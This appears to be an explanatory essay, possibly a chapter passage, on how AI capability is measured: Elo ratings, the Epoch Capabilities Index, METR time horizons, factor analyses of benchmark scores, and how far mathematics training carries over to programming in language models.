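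Researchers can rate AI models the same way, by asking users which of two answers they prefer or by treating each test question as an opponent. But twice the odds of winning doesn't always mean twice the ability. Lewis imagines Alice, who is 10% more productive than Bob at work. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will hire Alice almost every time, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. Alice's lead in "job Elo" is enormous with the first employer and tiny with the second, though her work is the same. This objection is weaker in chess, where being good mostly means winning. But even in chess, the best programs now almost never lose to people, and it would be strange to call them infinitely better.

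### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks run out of useful range within a few years, so Epoch AI combines dozens of them into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that every score follows the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

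C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α is how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic S-curve, which levels off at 100%. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusts them, along with the slopes, until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

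On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, a model with a capability of 2 scores σ(0), or 50%. Models with capabilities of 3, 4 and 5 score 73%, 88% and 95%, so equal steps in capability raise the score by 23 points, then 15, then 7. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 4 and the same slope, the same four models score 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. The gap between the two strongest models is 7 points on the easier benchmark and 23 on the harder one. Because different benchmarks can test the same models, Ho and colleagues can join many benchmarks into one long scale.

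Nobody can observe a model's capability directly, so the claim that going from 50% to 73% is as big an advance as going from 73% to 88% depends on the choice of σ, an S-curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, which accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the S-curve. The two curves fit about equally well, but on the straight line, going from 73% to 88% is only about two-thirds as big an advance as going from 50% to 73%.

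This matters more for individual gaps than for the broad trend. Lewis found a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their rank order, so a chart over several years looks much the same with almost any sensible curve, and would keep most of its shape even if it plotted only the ranks.

The zero and the unit are arbitrary too. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which is 66% more. Epoch AI rescaled the public index so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This puts GPT-4 at about 126 and shrinks GPT-5's lead to 19%. On both scales, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about a fifth of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Like Celsius, the ECI therefore allows comparisons of differences but not ratios, so "twice the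 ECI" has no meaning. Epoch also says that the index's absolute values have no meaning on their own.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses a unit that everyone knows. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people between one second and 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks and estimated the rest, gave the same tasks to AI models about eight times each, and fitted the formula

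P = σ(β(log h − log t))

P is the model's chance of success, and t is the time the task takes people. The slope β describes how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, since log h − log t is zero when t equals h, and σ(0) is 50%. The horizon is measured in human working time, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the models usually finish several times faster.

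With logarithms to base 2 and a slope of 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks, 73% of two-hour tasks and 88% of one-hour tasks. (Real slopes are gentler. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length for 80% success was four to six times shorter than for 50%.) These percentages match the ECI example because the formula is the same, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. However, METR fits a slope for each model and measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, while Ho and colleagues fit a slope for each benchmark and infer difficulty from the models' scores.

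The time horizon is measured in minutes, which have a true zero and so form a ratio scale. "Twice the time horizon" therefore means precisely that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people twice as long. Whether a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable depends on whether capability corresponds to the horizon h or to log h, and the formula works equally well either way.

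| Model | Horizon | Log₂ of the horizon in hours | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 0 | 12% |
| B | 2 hours | 1 | 27% |
| C | 4 hours | 2 | 50% |
| D | 8 hours | 3 | 73% |

If these four imaginary models came out a year apart, a chart of their horizons would curve steeply upwards, while a chart of the logarithms of the same results would be a straight line. The real measures behave like this. Ho and colleagues found that horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability on their original scale, with a good fit (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). Each extra 0.19 of capability doubles the horizon. One reader of Lewis's essay said that linear growth in ECI and exponential growth in horizons are the same thing in different units, which is about right arithmetically.

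Lewis's main example compares two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, which had one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to minutes, this routine upgrade added 426 minutes, more than the 293 that all earlier AI research had achieved. On a logarithmic reading, the upgrade was log₂(719/293), or about 1.3 doublings. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at two seconds, so getting from there to Opus 4.5 took about 13 doublings.

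Time-horizon estimates are imprecise. A lead METR researcher on time horizons (METR, 2026) gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval includes the 719-minute estimate for Opus 4.6. The researcher had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. If it was 6.5 hours (390 minutes) and the estimate for Opus 4.6 stayed the same, Opus 4.6's horizon would be less than twice Opus 4.5's. However, errors in the set of tasks tend to shift both models' estimates in the same direction, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either estimate.

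Lewis's point doesn't depend on these two models, because in any steady exponential, each doubling adds as much as everything before it. The same was true of Moore's transistors, but since people can count transistors, nobody found it absurd. It seems absurd here only because the minutes are supposed to stand for how capable a model is.

### The argument that no scale fits

Lewis's general argument begins with the theory of scales. Any claim about the size or speed of AI progress needs a scale with equal steps of capability, and a claim about doubling also needs a true zero. I don't think anyone disputes this.

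The next premise is that every available number measures right answers, wins against an opponent, or the length of tasks, rather than capability itself. A decent correlation between the measure and capability is enough to rank models, but comparing the sizes of the gaps between them requires the two to be almost exactly proportional. If Alice scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and Bob scores 4, she is probably better at mathematics, but that doesn't make her 50% better. Converting the scores to odds gives a ratio of 2.25, but that doesn't make her 2.25 times as good either.

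Lewis then argues that nobody has established such a proportion for AI, and that the steps on the fitted scales come from the modelling assumptions. This argument draws on a long dispute about human intelligence tests. The psychologist Joel Michell has argued that psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, assumes that those traits are quantities without showing that they are. IQ testers, for example, rank people by their results and fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the testers chose to define the scale that way.

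Michell also pointed out that a test with perfectly precise questions would rank people without measuring the distances between them. If everyone above a certain ability answered a given question correctly and everyone below it answered incorrectly, a person who passed ten questions would be better than a person who passed nine, but the answers would not show how far apart the questions were in difficulty. The intervals in a model like the ECI's can be estimated only because AI models sometimes fail easy tasks and pass hard ones. Lewis mentions a possible answer to Michell, that this inconsistency may be real information about ability, because even an expert has only some probability of solving a given problem. Michell's objection stands if the inconsistency is mostly noise in the tests.

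Researchers could remove part of the assumption by using only benchmarks with the same slope. A given step in C would then multiply the odds of success by the same factor on all of them, just as an Elo lead does against any opponent. This would make C a good interval scale for the ability to answer benchmark questions. Lewis objects that the scale would still need a link to the skill the questions were supposed to test.

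Time horizons don't depend on an invented unit, so Lewis makes a separate argument about them. Lewis supposes that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, roughly as 10^(difficulty − ability). A child working out a multiplication needs a little longer than an adult who remembers the answer, but an ordinary adult might need many weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics can answer in an afternoon. Psychologists do find this multiplicative spread in completion times. If the supposition is right, a model that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing horizon, and the exponential will come from how long people take. This is plausible, but it assumes that difficulty has a natural scale apart from time, and the rest of Lewis's argument gives good reasons to doubt that.

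The last premise is that taking the numbers literally leads to conclusions that hardly anyone accepts, such as the one about Opus 4.6. Lewis concludes that current measures usually show which model is better but not by how much, so we can't use them to determine whether AI capability is growing exponentially. I find this convincing for "twice as capable" but less so for rough comparisons of step size. Lewis grants that people can often see that one gap is bigger than another without a unit, for example that the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is.

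### Whether difficulty has a unit of time

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 online essay, raises another objection to the time horizon by questioning whether all kinds of difficulty can be expressed in hours. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to say that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. Shovelling a canal across Mexico is hard because of the physical work, while persuading a head of state to end a war is hard for quite different reasons. There is also no sensible answer, according to the essay, to what the time horizon of Isaac Newton's mind would be.

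METR's definition of a task rules out some of these examples. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once, and much of the canal could be divided up in the same way. Shannon's work couldn't be divided like this, so the comparison with Amundsen remains a problem. None of METR's tasks are like either of them. They are self-contained, with exact instructions and automatic scoring, and the essay argues that companies can train models on this kind of task, and that the results therefore exaggerate what the models can do elsewhere.

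Within METR's own field, the evidence that task length tracks difficulty is mixed. Kwa and colleagues found that the models' average success rate fell quite regularly as the logarithm of the time people needed rose, so length tracks difficulty in this set of tasks. But METR also gave GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so something besides length made the difference.

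A task's length also depends on who is being timed. When Kwa and colleagues used real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Because this factor varies, switching from maintainers' times to contractors' times can change which of two tasks is longer. If contractors were always ten times slower, the switch would only change the unit, like going from feet to metres, and every doubling would still be a doubling.

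The gaps are larger across fields. METR's 2026 note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models have to use a computer by looking at the screen, and a horizon of only about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at making coffee in the real world. If human time were a common unit of difficulty for AI, a model would have roughly the same horizon for every kind of work. One comment on the essay replies that AI minds have different limits from human ones, so a measure could describe AI well without describing Newton. Another replies that the trend could be a reliable regularity even if nobody can explain it. Both replies support using a horizon for one kind of work, but neither gives a unit for comparing different kinds.

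### What the existing measures can support

Epoch AI treats the ECI as linear. In theory, it says, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150, and a steeper line means faster progress. Some evidence supports this. Ho and colleagues estimated capability without using release dates or training computation, yet the leading models' capability rose at a fairly steady rate over time and in proportion to the logarithm of training computation. Making several relationships simple is a point in a scale's favour, and physicists arrived at a good temperature scale partly by looking for simple laws. But the exponential of C would also make the trend over time simple, as steady exponential growth, so we can't use simplicity to choose between the two scales.

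A claim about how impressive an advance was can at least be compared with what people thought. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 was about 0.6 above GPT-3 and GPT-5 was about 1.0 above GPT-4, but many people were more impressed by GPT-4's advance. By Lewis's figures, GPT-5's advance in time horizon, measured in minutes, was about 30 times as large as GPT-4's. Which advance was bigger therefore depends on the measure. Ho and colleagues suggest that people noticed GPT-5's improvement less because many other models had come out in between, and they warn that their data on early models are sparse. Either explanation may be right, but if so, the public's impressions can't confirm that the scale is linear.

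Another defence of time horizons is that hours matter in themselves. Employers pay for work by the hour, and *How to game the METR plot*, though critical of how people use METR's chart, calls task length a better guide than accuracy to AI's effects on the economy. On this view, doubling the horizon doubles something useful, whatever it means for intelligence. The 2026 METR note cautions that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over, because some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more, and because a model that fails half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model could do it.

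Lewis prefers money as a measure of AI's economic effects, since people at least know what it is worth. Revenue is a ratio scale, so "twice the revenue" has a clear meaning without a theory of intelligence. But revenue depends on prices and competition as well as model quality, and extrapolating its trend can give absurd results, as with any other trend. One of Lewis's readers calculated that Anthropic's revenue would match the rest of the world economy in about three years if its trend continued.

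Many forecasts require only that capabilities can be ranked and that the trend has been regular so far. To predict when a model will first have a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, a forecaster can draw a straight line through the logarithms or an exponential curve through the hours. Both give the same date, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide which axis shows true capability. Kwa and colleagues' main forecast is of this kind and could be right even if every objection to the scale is correct. Choosing a scale doesn't settle whether the trend will continue. The METR author notes that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, one assumption about whether successive doublings get easier can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

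## Whether AI systems have one general ability

Drawing a single curve for AI capability means assuming that one number can describe how capable each model is. This assumption is explicit in the ECI, which gives every model one capability score. If models could be far ahead in software and far behind in mathematics, one curve couldn't describe their progress in both. Psychologists have debated a similar question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a "general intelligence" to explain it.

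### The positive manifold and the general factor

Psychologists call it a positive manifold when every test in a set correlates positively with every other. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means that high scores on one test don't tend to go with either high or low scores on the other. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across all the tests, typically 40 to 50% in people.

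The scores of five imaginary AI models show how the calculation works.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 20 | 65 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 75 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 80 |

E comes first and D second on every test, while the other three rank in a different order each time. Every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7, so the scores form a positive manifold.

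Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the scores that differs most from model to model. Analysts usually first rescale each test to a mean of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, so that tests with widely spread scores don't count for more. Three tests then have a total variance of 3. Every correlation here is 0.7, so the best weights are equal, and the weighted sum (with weights whose squares add up to 1) has a variance of 1 + 0.7 + 0.7, or 2.4. This first component accounts for 2.4/3, or 80%, of the variance, and two smaller components account for 10% each. For k tests that all have the same correlation r, the first component's share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

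Models A, B and C get exactly the same score on the first component, although C scores 20 points higher than A in mathematics and 10 points lower in programming. A component can therefore account for 80% of the variance across five models without reflecting any of the differences among three of them.

Factor analysis is similar to PCA. It treats each score as the sum of a part that comes from shared factors and a part specific to that test, including luck. A test's loading on a factor is how strongly its score depends on that factor. Factor analysis models only the variation that tests share, while PCA summarizes all the variation in scores, so percentages from the two methods are only roughly comparable.

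Neither method can show why the scores rise and fall together. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes the general factor as a statistical regularity from the general factor as a cause, meaning a single capacity that makes a person or a model good at many things. The regularity can exist without the cause, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. Suppose models have 100 independent abilities and each test draws on a random 70 of them. Two tests will share about 49 abilities, so their scores will have a correlation of about 49/70, or 0.7, as in the table. The first component would then summarize the scores well without causing them, as a price index summarizes prices without raising them.

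### How many factors researchers have found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public set of tests, and found three factors. Comprehension accounted for 33% of the variance, predicting the next word of ordinary text for 31%, and reasoning for 17%. School arithmetic and competition mathematics both belonged to the reasoning factor, and none of the tasks involved programming.

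The three factors were positively correlated, at between 0.22 and 0.51, so a weaker general factor could still underlie them. The statistical fit was also poor, as Burnell and colleagues had expected with so few models. The fit index was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Models that had extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). If a single ability governed both skills, these models should be better at both or worse at both. But this wasn't an experiment, and the models also differed in other ways, so the result is only weak evidence against a single ability.

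Ilić and Gignac used far more models and found a strong general factor. They removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 models on a public leaderboard, which left 591. The 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, well above the human figure, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected separate factors for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge, but a statistical model with those factors didn't produce a sensible solution. They settled on the general factor plus a smaller one shared by the reading and knowledge tests. A set of mathematics questions had the highest loading on the general factor, at 0.96, so mathematics was the best single guide to performance on the other tests in these data.

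Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and their similarity probably strengthened the general factor. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their tests cover a narrower range than a full human test battery and don't measure spatial ability. They also leave open whether the factor represents intelligence or "achievement", as when a student does well in every subject by revising hard for all of them.

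Later analyses also find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The study used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep, comparing each factor with the largest that random data of the same shape would produce. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for almost 70% of the variance in another dataset, but up to three factors passed the same kind of test.

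Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that if mathematical ability is separate, scores on different mathematics tests should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on history or geography. Epoch AI has compared benchmarks in this way, using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two in mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as one in mathematics and one in coding. The correlation is higher within categories, as expected if the abilities are separate, but the difference is small. Models' ranks in coding predict their ranks on a mathematics test almost as well as their ranks on another mathematics test do.

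In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for differences between models that a single number misses. He took the ECI benchmarks from 2023 or later, kept the models with at least eight scores, and filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models, which can exaggerate an existing pattern. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only just larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham called this component "Claudiness" because the five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

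The number of factors depends heavily on which models and tests go into the analysis. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who build profiles of AI abilities, points out that factor analysis can detect an ability only if models differ in it. If all of them can spell, or none can plan a week's work, spelling or planning won't appear as a factor. The team prefers to define 18 abilities in advance, including reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge, and to rate how much of each a task requires. It also argues that one to three abilities can't account for models' uneven performance. The imaginary scores above suggest otherwise, since A, B and C have uneven profiles even though one component accounts for 80% of the variance. But the team is right that a large first component is little help in predicting which tasks a particular model will fail.

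A 2026 extension of the ECI gives each model four abilities instead of one. Leaving aside lucky guesses, it assumes that

score = σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − D)

where C₁ to C₄ are the model's abilities, a₁ to a₄ are the weights a benchmark gives them, D is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is the same S-curve as before. The abilities are added together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that define them most clearly: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. FrontierMath falls mostly on the science axis and the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro on the agentic one, so this analysis does partly separate mathematics from software.

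The four-ability version predicted withheld scores much better than a single ability did. However, only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs at first produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new releases usually improve on their predecessors. The data also included people, who find many abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern. The better predictions are good evidence that there is more than one ability, but they don't show that there are exactly four.

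### Why the scores might rise together

Newer AI models are better at nearly everything, so two tests can correlate strongly even if they have nothing in common except that developers have made progress on both. Similarly, among children aged four to twelve, the taller ones know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Epoch AI illustrates the problem with METR's time horizons, which cover models from 2019 to 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order.

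In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, but release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. To remove the effect of release date, Krakauer drew a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line. All the correlations stayed positive, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variance. Models that were unusually good for their date on one benchmark therefore tended to be unusually good on the others, so the passage of time can't fully explain the correlations.

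Krakauer also analysed models from the same period together, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programs.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall in the first component's share of the variance to developers first taking the same approach, with larger models and more data, and then specialising. In the last period, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 did better on problems that benefit from long chains of steps. But nearly half of the fall from 92% to 64% came before the first reasoning model. The 64% figure is also based on only four models, too few for parallel analysis, and no second component passed parallel analysis in any period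 where Krakauer could apply it. When Krakauer analysed models from all the periods together, the first component's share on the four benchmarks stayed above 90%.

Another possible explanation for the fall is that several of these benchmarks were nearly too easy by late 2024. When all the models score close to 100%, the remaining differences are mostly luck, and luck on one test doesn't correlate with luck on another. Krakauer acknowledges that a saturated benchmark is useless for factor analysis. The general factor may have weakened as models specialised, but these data can't show by how much.

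The correlations between individual tests are more relevant to mathematics and software than the general factor is. After Krakauer removed the effect of release date, school arithmetic correlated most strongly with writing short programs (0.90), and competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.86). School arithmetic and graduate-level science had the weakest correlation (0.47). Mathematics tests therefore didn't group separately from software tests. The grouping may reflect difficulty, because tests of similar difficulty distinguish between the same models and so tend to correlate more.

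Krakauer also argues that some abilities trade off against each other, because most correlations turn negative once the first component is removed. Removing the component produces much of this pattern by itself, just as subtracting a student's average mark from each of their marks has to make some of the results negative. With five tests of about equal weight and equal remaining variance, the remaining correlations must average about −1/4, and Krakauer found −0.24. Negative correlations between particular pairs may still mean something, but the average across all pairs is no evidence that getting better at one skill makes a model worse at another.

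Model size also affects scores on many tasks at once. Kearns analysed public leaderboard results on 19 language and reasoning tasks and found that one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Scores on this factor rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When Kearns let size affect the abilities directly and replaced straight lines with S-curves, the analysis produced two large factors, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. Because Kearns made both changes at once, size may not explain the whole split. In a simpler check, subtracting the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

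But it isn't clear that researchers should subtract the effect of size. If larger models are better at everything because size increases some general ability, subtracting that effect removes part of what the researcher is looking for. Correcting for release date has the same problem. These corrections show how much of the pattern is associated with size or time, but not whether size and time act through one ability or many.

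Two further influences are harder to remove. Developers train their models on much the same text from the internet, which contains mathematics, code and history together. A model that learns from more of this text could improve at all three even if it learned each separately. Developers also compete on the same benchmarks. When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table of nineteen benchmarks on which the model led. A company with the money to work on all of these benchmarks will tend to do well across them.

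### The deep and contingent explanations

Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only increase that one ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work.

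AI's history has examples of both. DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text, and soon did better than specialised programs at many language tasks. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models up to 2025 were excellent at that but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers were also spending heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if general improvement were enough. Burnham grants that they might do this even if such training carried over well to other tasks.

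In the deep world, a forecaster could follow the Moore's-law curve for one ability and expect the rest to keep up. In the contingent world, progress could be just as fast and broad, but only while developers kept funding work on each ability. If a company stopped working on mathematics, its mathematics curve would flatten even if its software curve kept rising.

One test Burnham suggests is to find an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for and see whether it follows the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar by adapting three psychological tests, for abstract patterns, spatial memory and switching between rules. Across ten models, the average of the three had a correlation of 0.86 with ordinary benchmarks, which favours the deep explanation. But scores on pattern puzzles presented as images had a correlation of only 0.09 with those benchmarks. The models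 were generally worse with images than with text, while people in a small comparison group found the text version of the pattern puzzles harder. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but an ability to reason about patterns in any form should have carried over better from text to images.

### Training one skill and measuring others

Experiments can get around many of these problems. Researchers can train a model further on mathematics alone and compare how well it programs before and after. Both versions have the same size and earlier training, so any difference comes from the added mathematics training. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used the same mathematics problems for two kinds of training. In reinforcement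 learning, the model tried each problem several times, and the training reinforced the attempts that reached the right answer. In imitation training, the model learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model.

| Test (% correct) | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
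| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Both methods raised the mathematics score by about 25 points, but reinforcement learning also raised the programming score by 11 points, while the other method lowered it. This couldn't happen in a strictly deep world, where better mathematics would mean more of the single ability and therefore better programming. The results don't fit a strictly contingent world either, because reinforcement learning improved programming without training on any programming problems.

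Some of the improvement may not be new ability. Algebra and geometry problems seem unlikely to have taught the model most of what it needed to go from 11% to 65% in planning. Before the training, it had mostly learned to continue text, and it may have lacked the habit of working through a question and giving a clear final answer. Practice in almost any subject could teach that habit.

Other experiments support this interpretation. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a smaller Qwen model gained about 20 points in competition mathematics after training in any of four subjects, including puzzles. But its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly with training in logic and puzzles. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports the same division across six subjects. Mathematics, code and science benefited from training in other subjects, while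 logic, simulation and reasoning about tables needed their own training. Mathematics, code and science are common in the text that models first learn from. Training in another subject may therefore bring out mathematical skill that a model already has, and there is less skill to bring out in subjects the model has rarely seen.

Researchers can check whether training brings out old skills or creates new ones by giving a model many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries before training already has some way of solving it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave models up to 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, models usually did better on the first try but solved fewer problems within 1,024 tries than before, especially in mathematics. This is consistent with training mostly making a model rely on its more successful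 methods. In one exception, a puzzle task that the Qwen model rarely solved before training, mathematical training raised the share it solved within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%.

The same experiments weaken the case that gains from reinforcement learning generally carry over to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. The Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions, so it may have had less to gain from learning how to answer questions and more to lose.

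Cheng and colleagues attribute these results to the strategies a model tends to use. Suppose a model uses strategy A on a programming problem half the time, strategy B 30% of the time and strategy C 20% of the time, and only B and C work. It succeeds on 50% of its attempts. If it stops using C after mathematical training but keeps using A and B in the same proportions, its success rate falls to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. If it stops using A instead, it always succeeds. The effect on programming therefore depends on whether the strategies that help in mathematics also work in programming, and on how often the model used each strategy before training. When Cheng and colleagues compared answers to 240 questions before and after training, the average number of strategies per question (in equal samples of answers) fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that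 hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model, which may have used it very rarely or never.

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It distinguishes enumeration, which eliminates wrong answers one at a time, from derivation, which rules out many at once. A model can reason validly and score well in training but still do badly on unfamiliar tasks if it has learned the wrong kind of strategy. Changing which strategies training encouraged considerably improved results on unfamiliar tasks. If this is right, two models with the same mathematics score can differ in how much their mathematical ability helps them on other tasks.

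Mathematics and programming seem closer to each other than to most other work. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models with their versions before reinforcement learning. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 points in the subjects covered by the training and fell by 3.2 points in the others. Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a different area. Training in either mathematics or programming improved the other, but neither helped much with law, finance or medicine. The researchers attribute this to the exact, ordered steps that mathematics and code both require, whereas a legal question may depend on judgement and incomplete information. Training on such knowledge-based questions did help with mathematics and code, which fits the idea that those two subjects benefit from almost any training.

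Training on mathematics sometimes improves a model's programming more than training on programming improves its mathematics. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trains models to choose the best of several proposed answers. Training on mathematics made them better at choosing between programs, but training on programs helped only a little with mathematics. One likely reason is that mathematical answers are easier to check. A program with a bug can pass a short set of tests, so the model is sometimes rewarded for choosing a bad answer. *ROSS* (2026) reports a similar difference in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Mathematical training improved its results on every programming and instruction-following benchmark in the comparison, while programming training left its mathematics about the same. One contest score fell by 1.8 points, and two others rose by 1.6 and 2.7.

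In *ROSS*, the Qwen model's programming improved when it imitated its own successful solutions to mathematics problems, and it improved more than with the method the paper proposes. Imitation therefore doesn't have to damage other skills, and the model in Huan and colleagues' experiment may have lost programming ability because it was copying another model's way of working. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that imitating a larger Qwen model's solutions did much broader damage to Gemma than to the smaller Qwen.

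Skills carry over less well when a new task needs something the model hasn't learned. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained on basic ways of organising data in one dimension. This training helped little when the models had to organise points in several dimensions, which requires choosing a dimension at each step and splitting the points along it. It also gave only modest gains on familiar problems presented as realistic stories in ordinary language. A model may therefore improve at precisely defined exercises in both mathematics and programming without improving much at the vaguer work that employers want.

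These experiments fit neither of Burnham's worlds exactly. Mathematics and programming share useful strategies and habits, so progress in one often helps the other, but how much it helps depends on the model and how it learns. Most of the models had between 1.5 and 35 billion parameters, and larger ones may transfer skills better. For now, a rise in both curves is weak evidence of a single ability, because the leading developers train their models on mathematics and software at the same time.

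## Growth in computing power, cost and software ability

Computing power, cost and software ability have all changed exponentially in recent years, but at quite different rates. Computing power and cost have true units, so people can check whether either has doubled. Software ability is harder to measure, and the best-known curve for it, METR's time horizon, is based on a few hundred tasks.

### Computing power and prices

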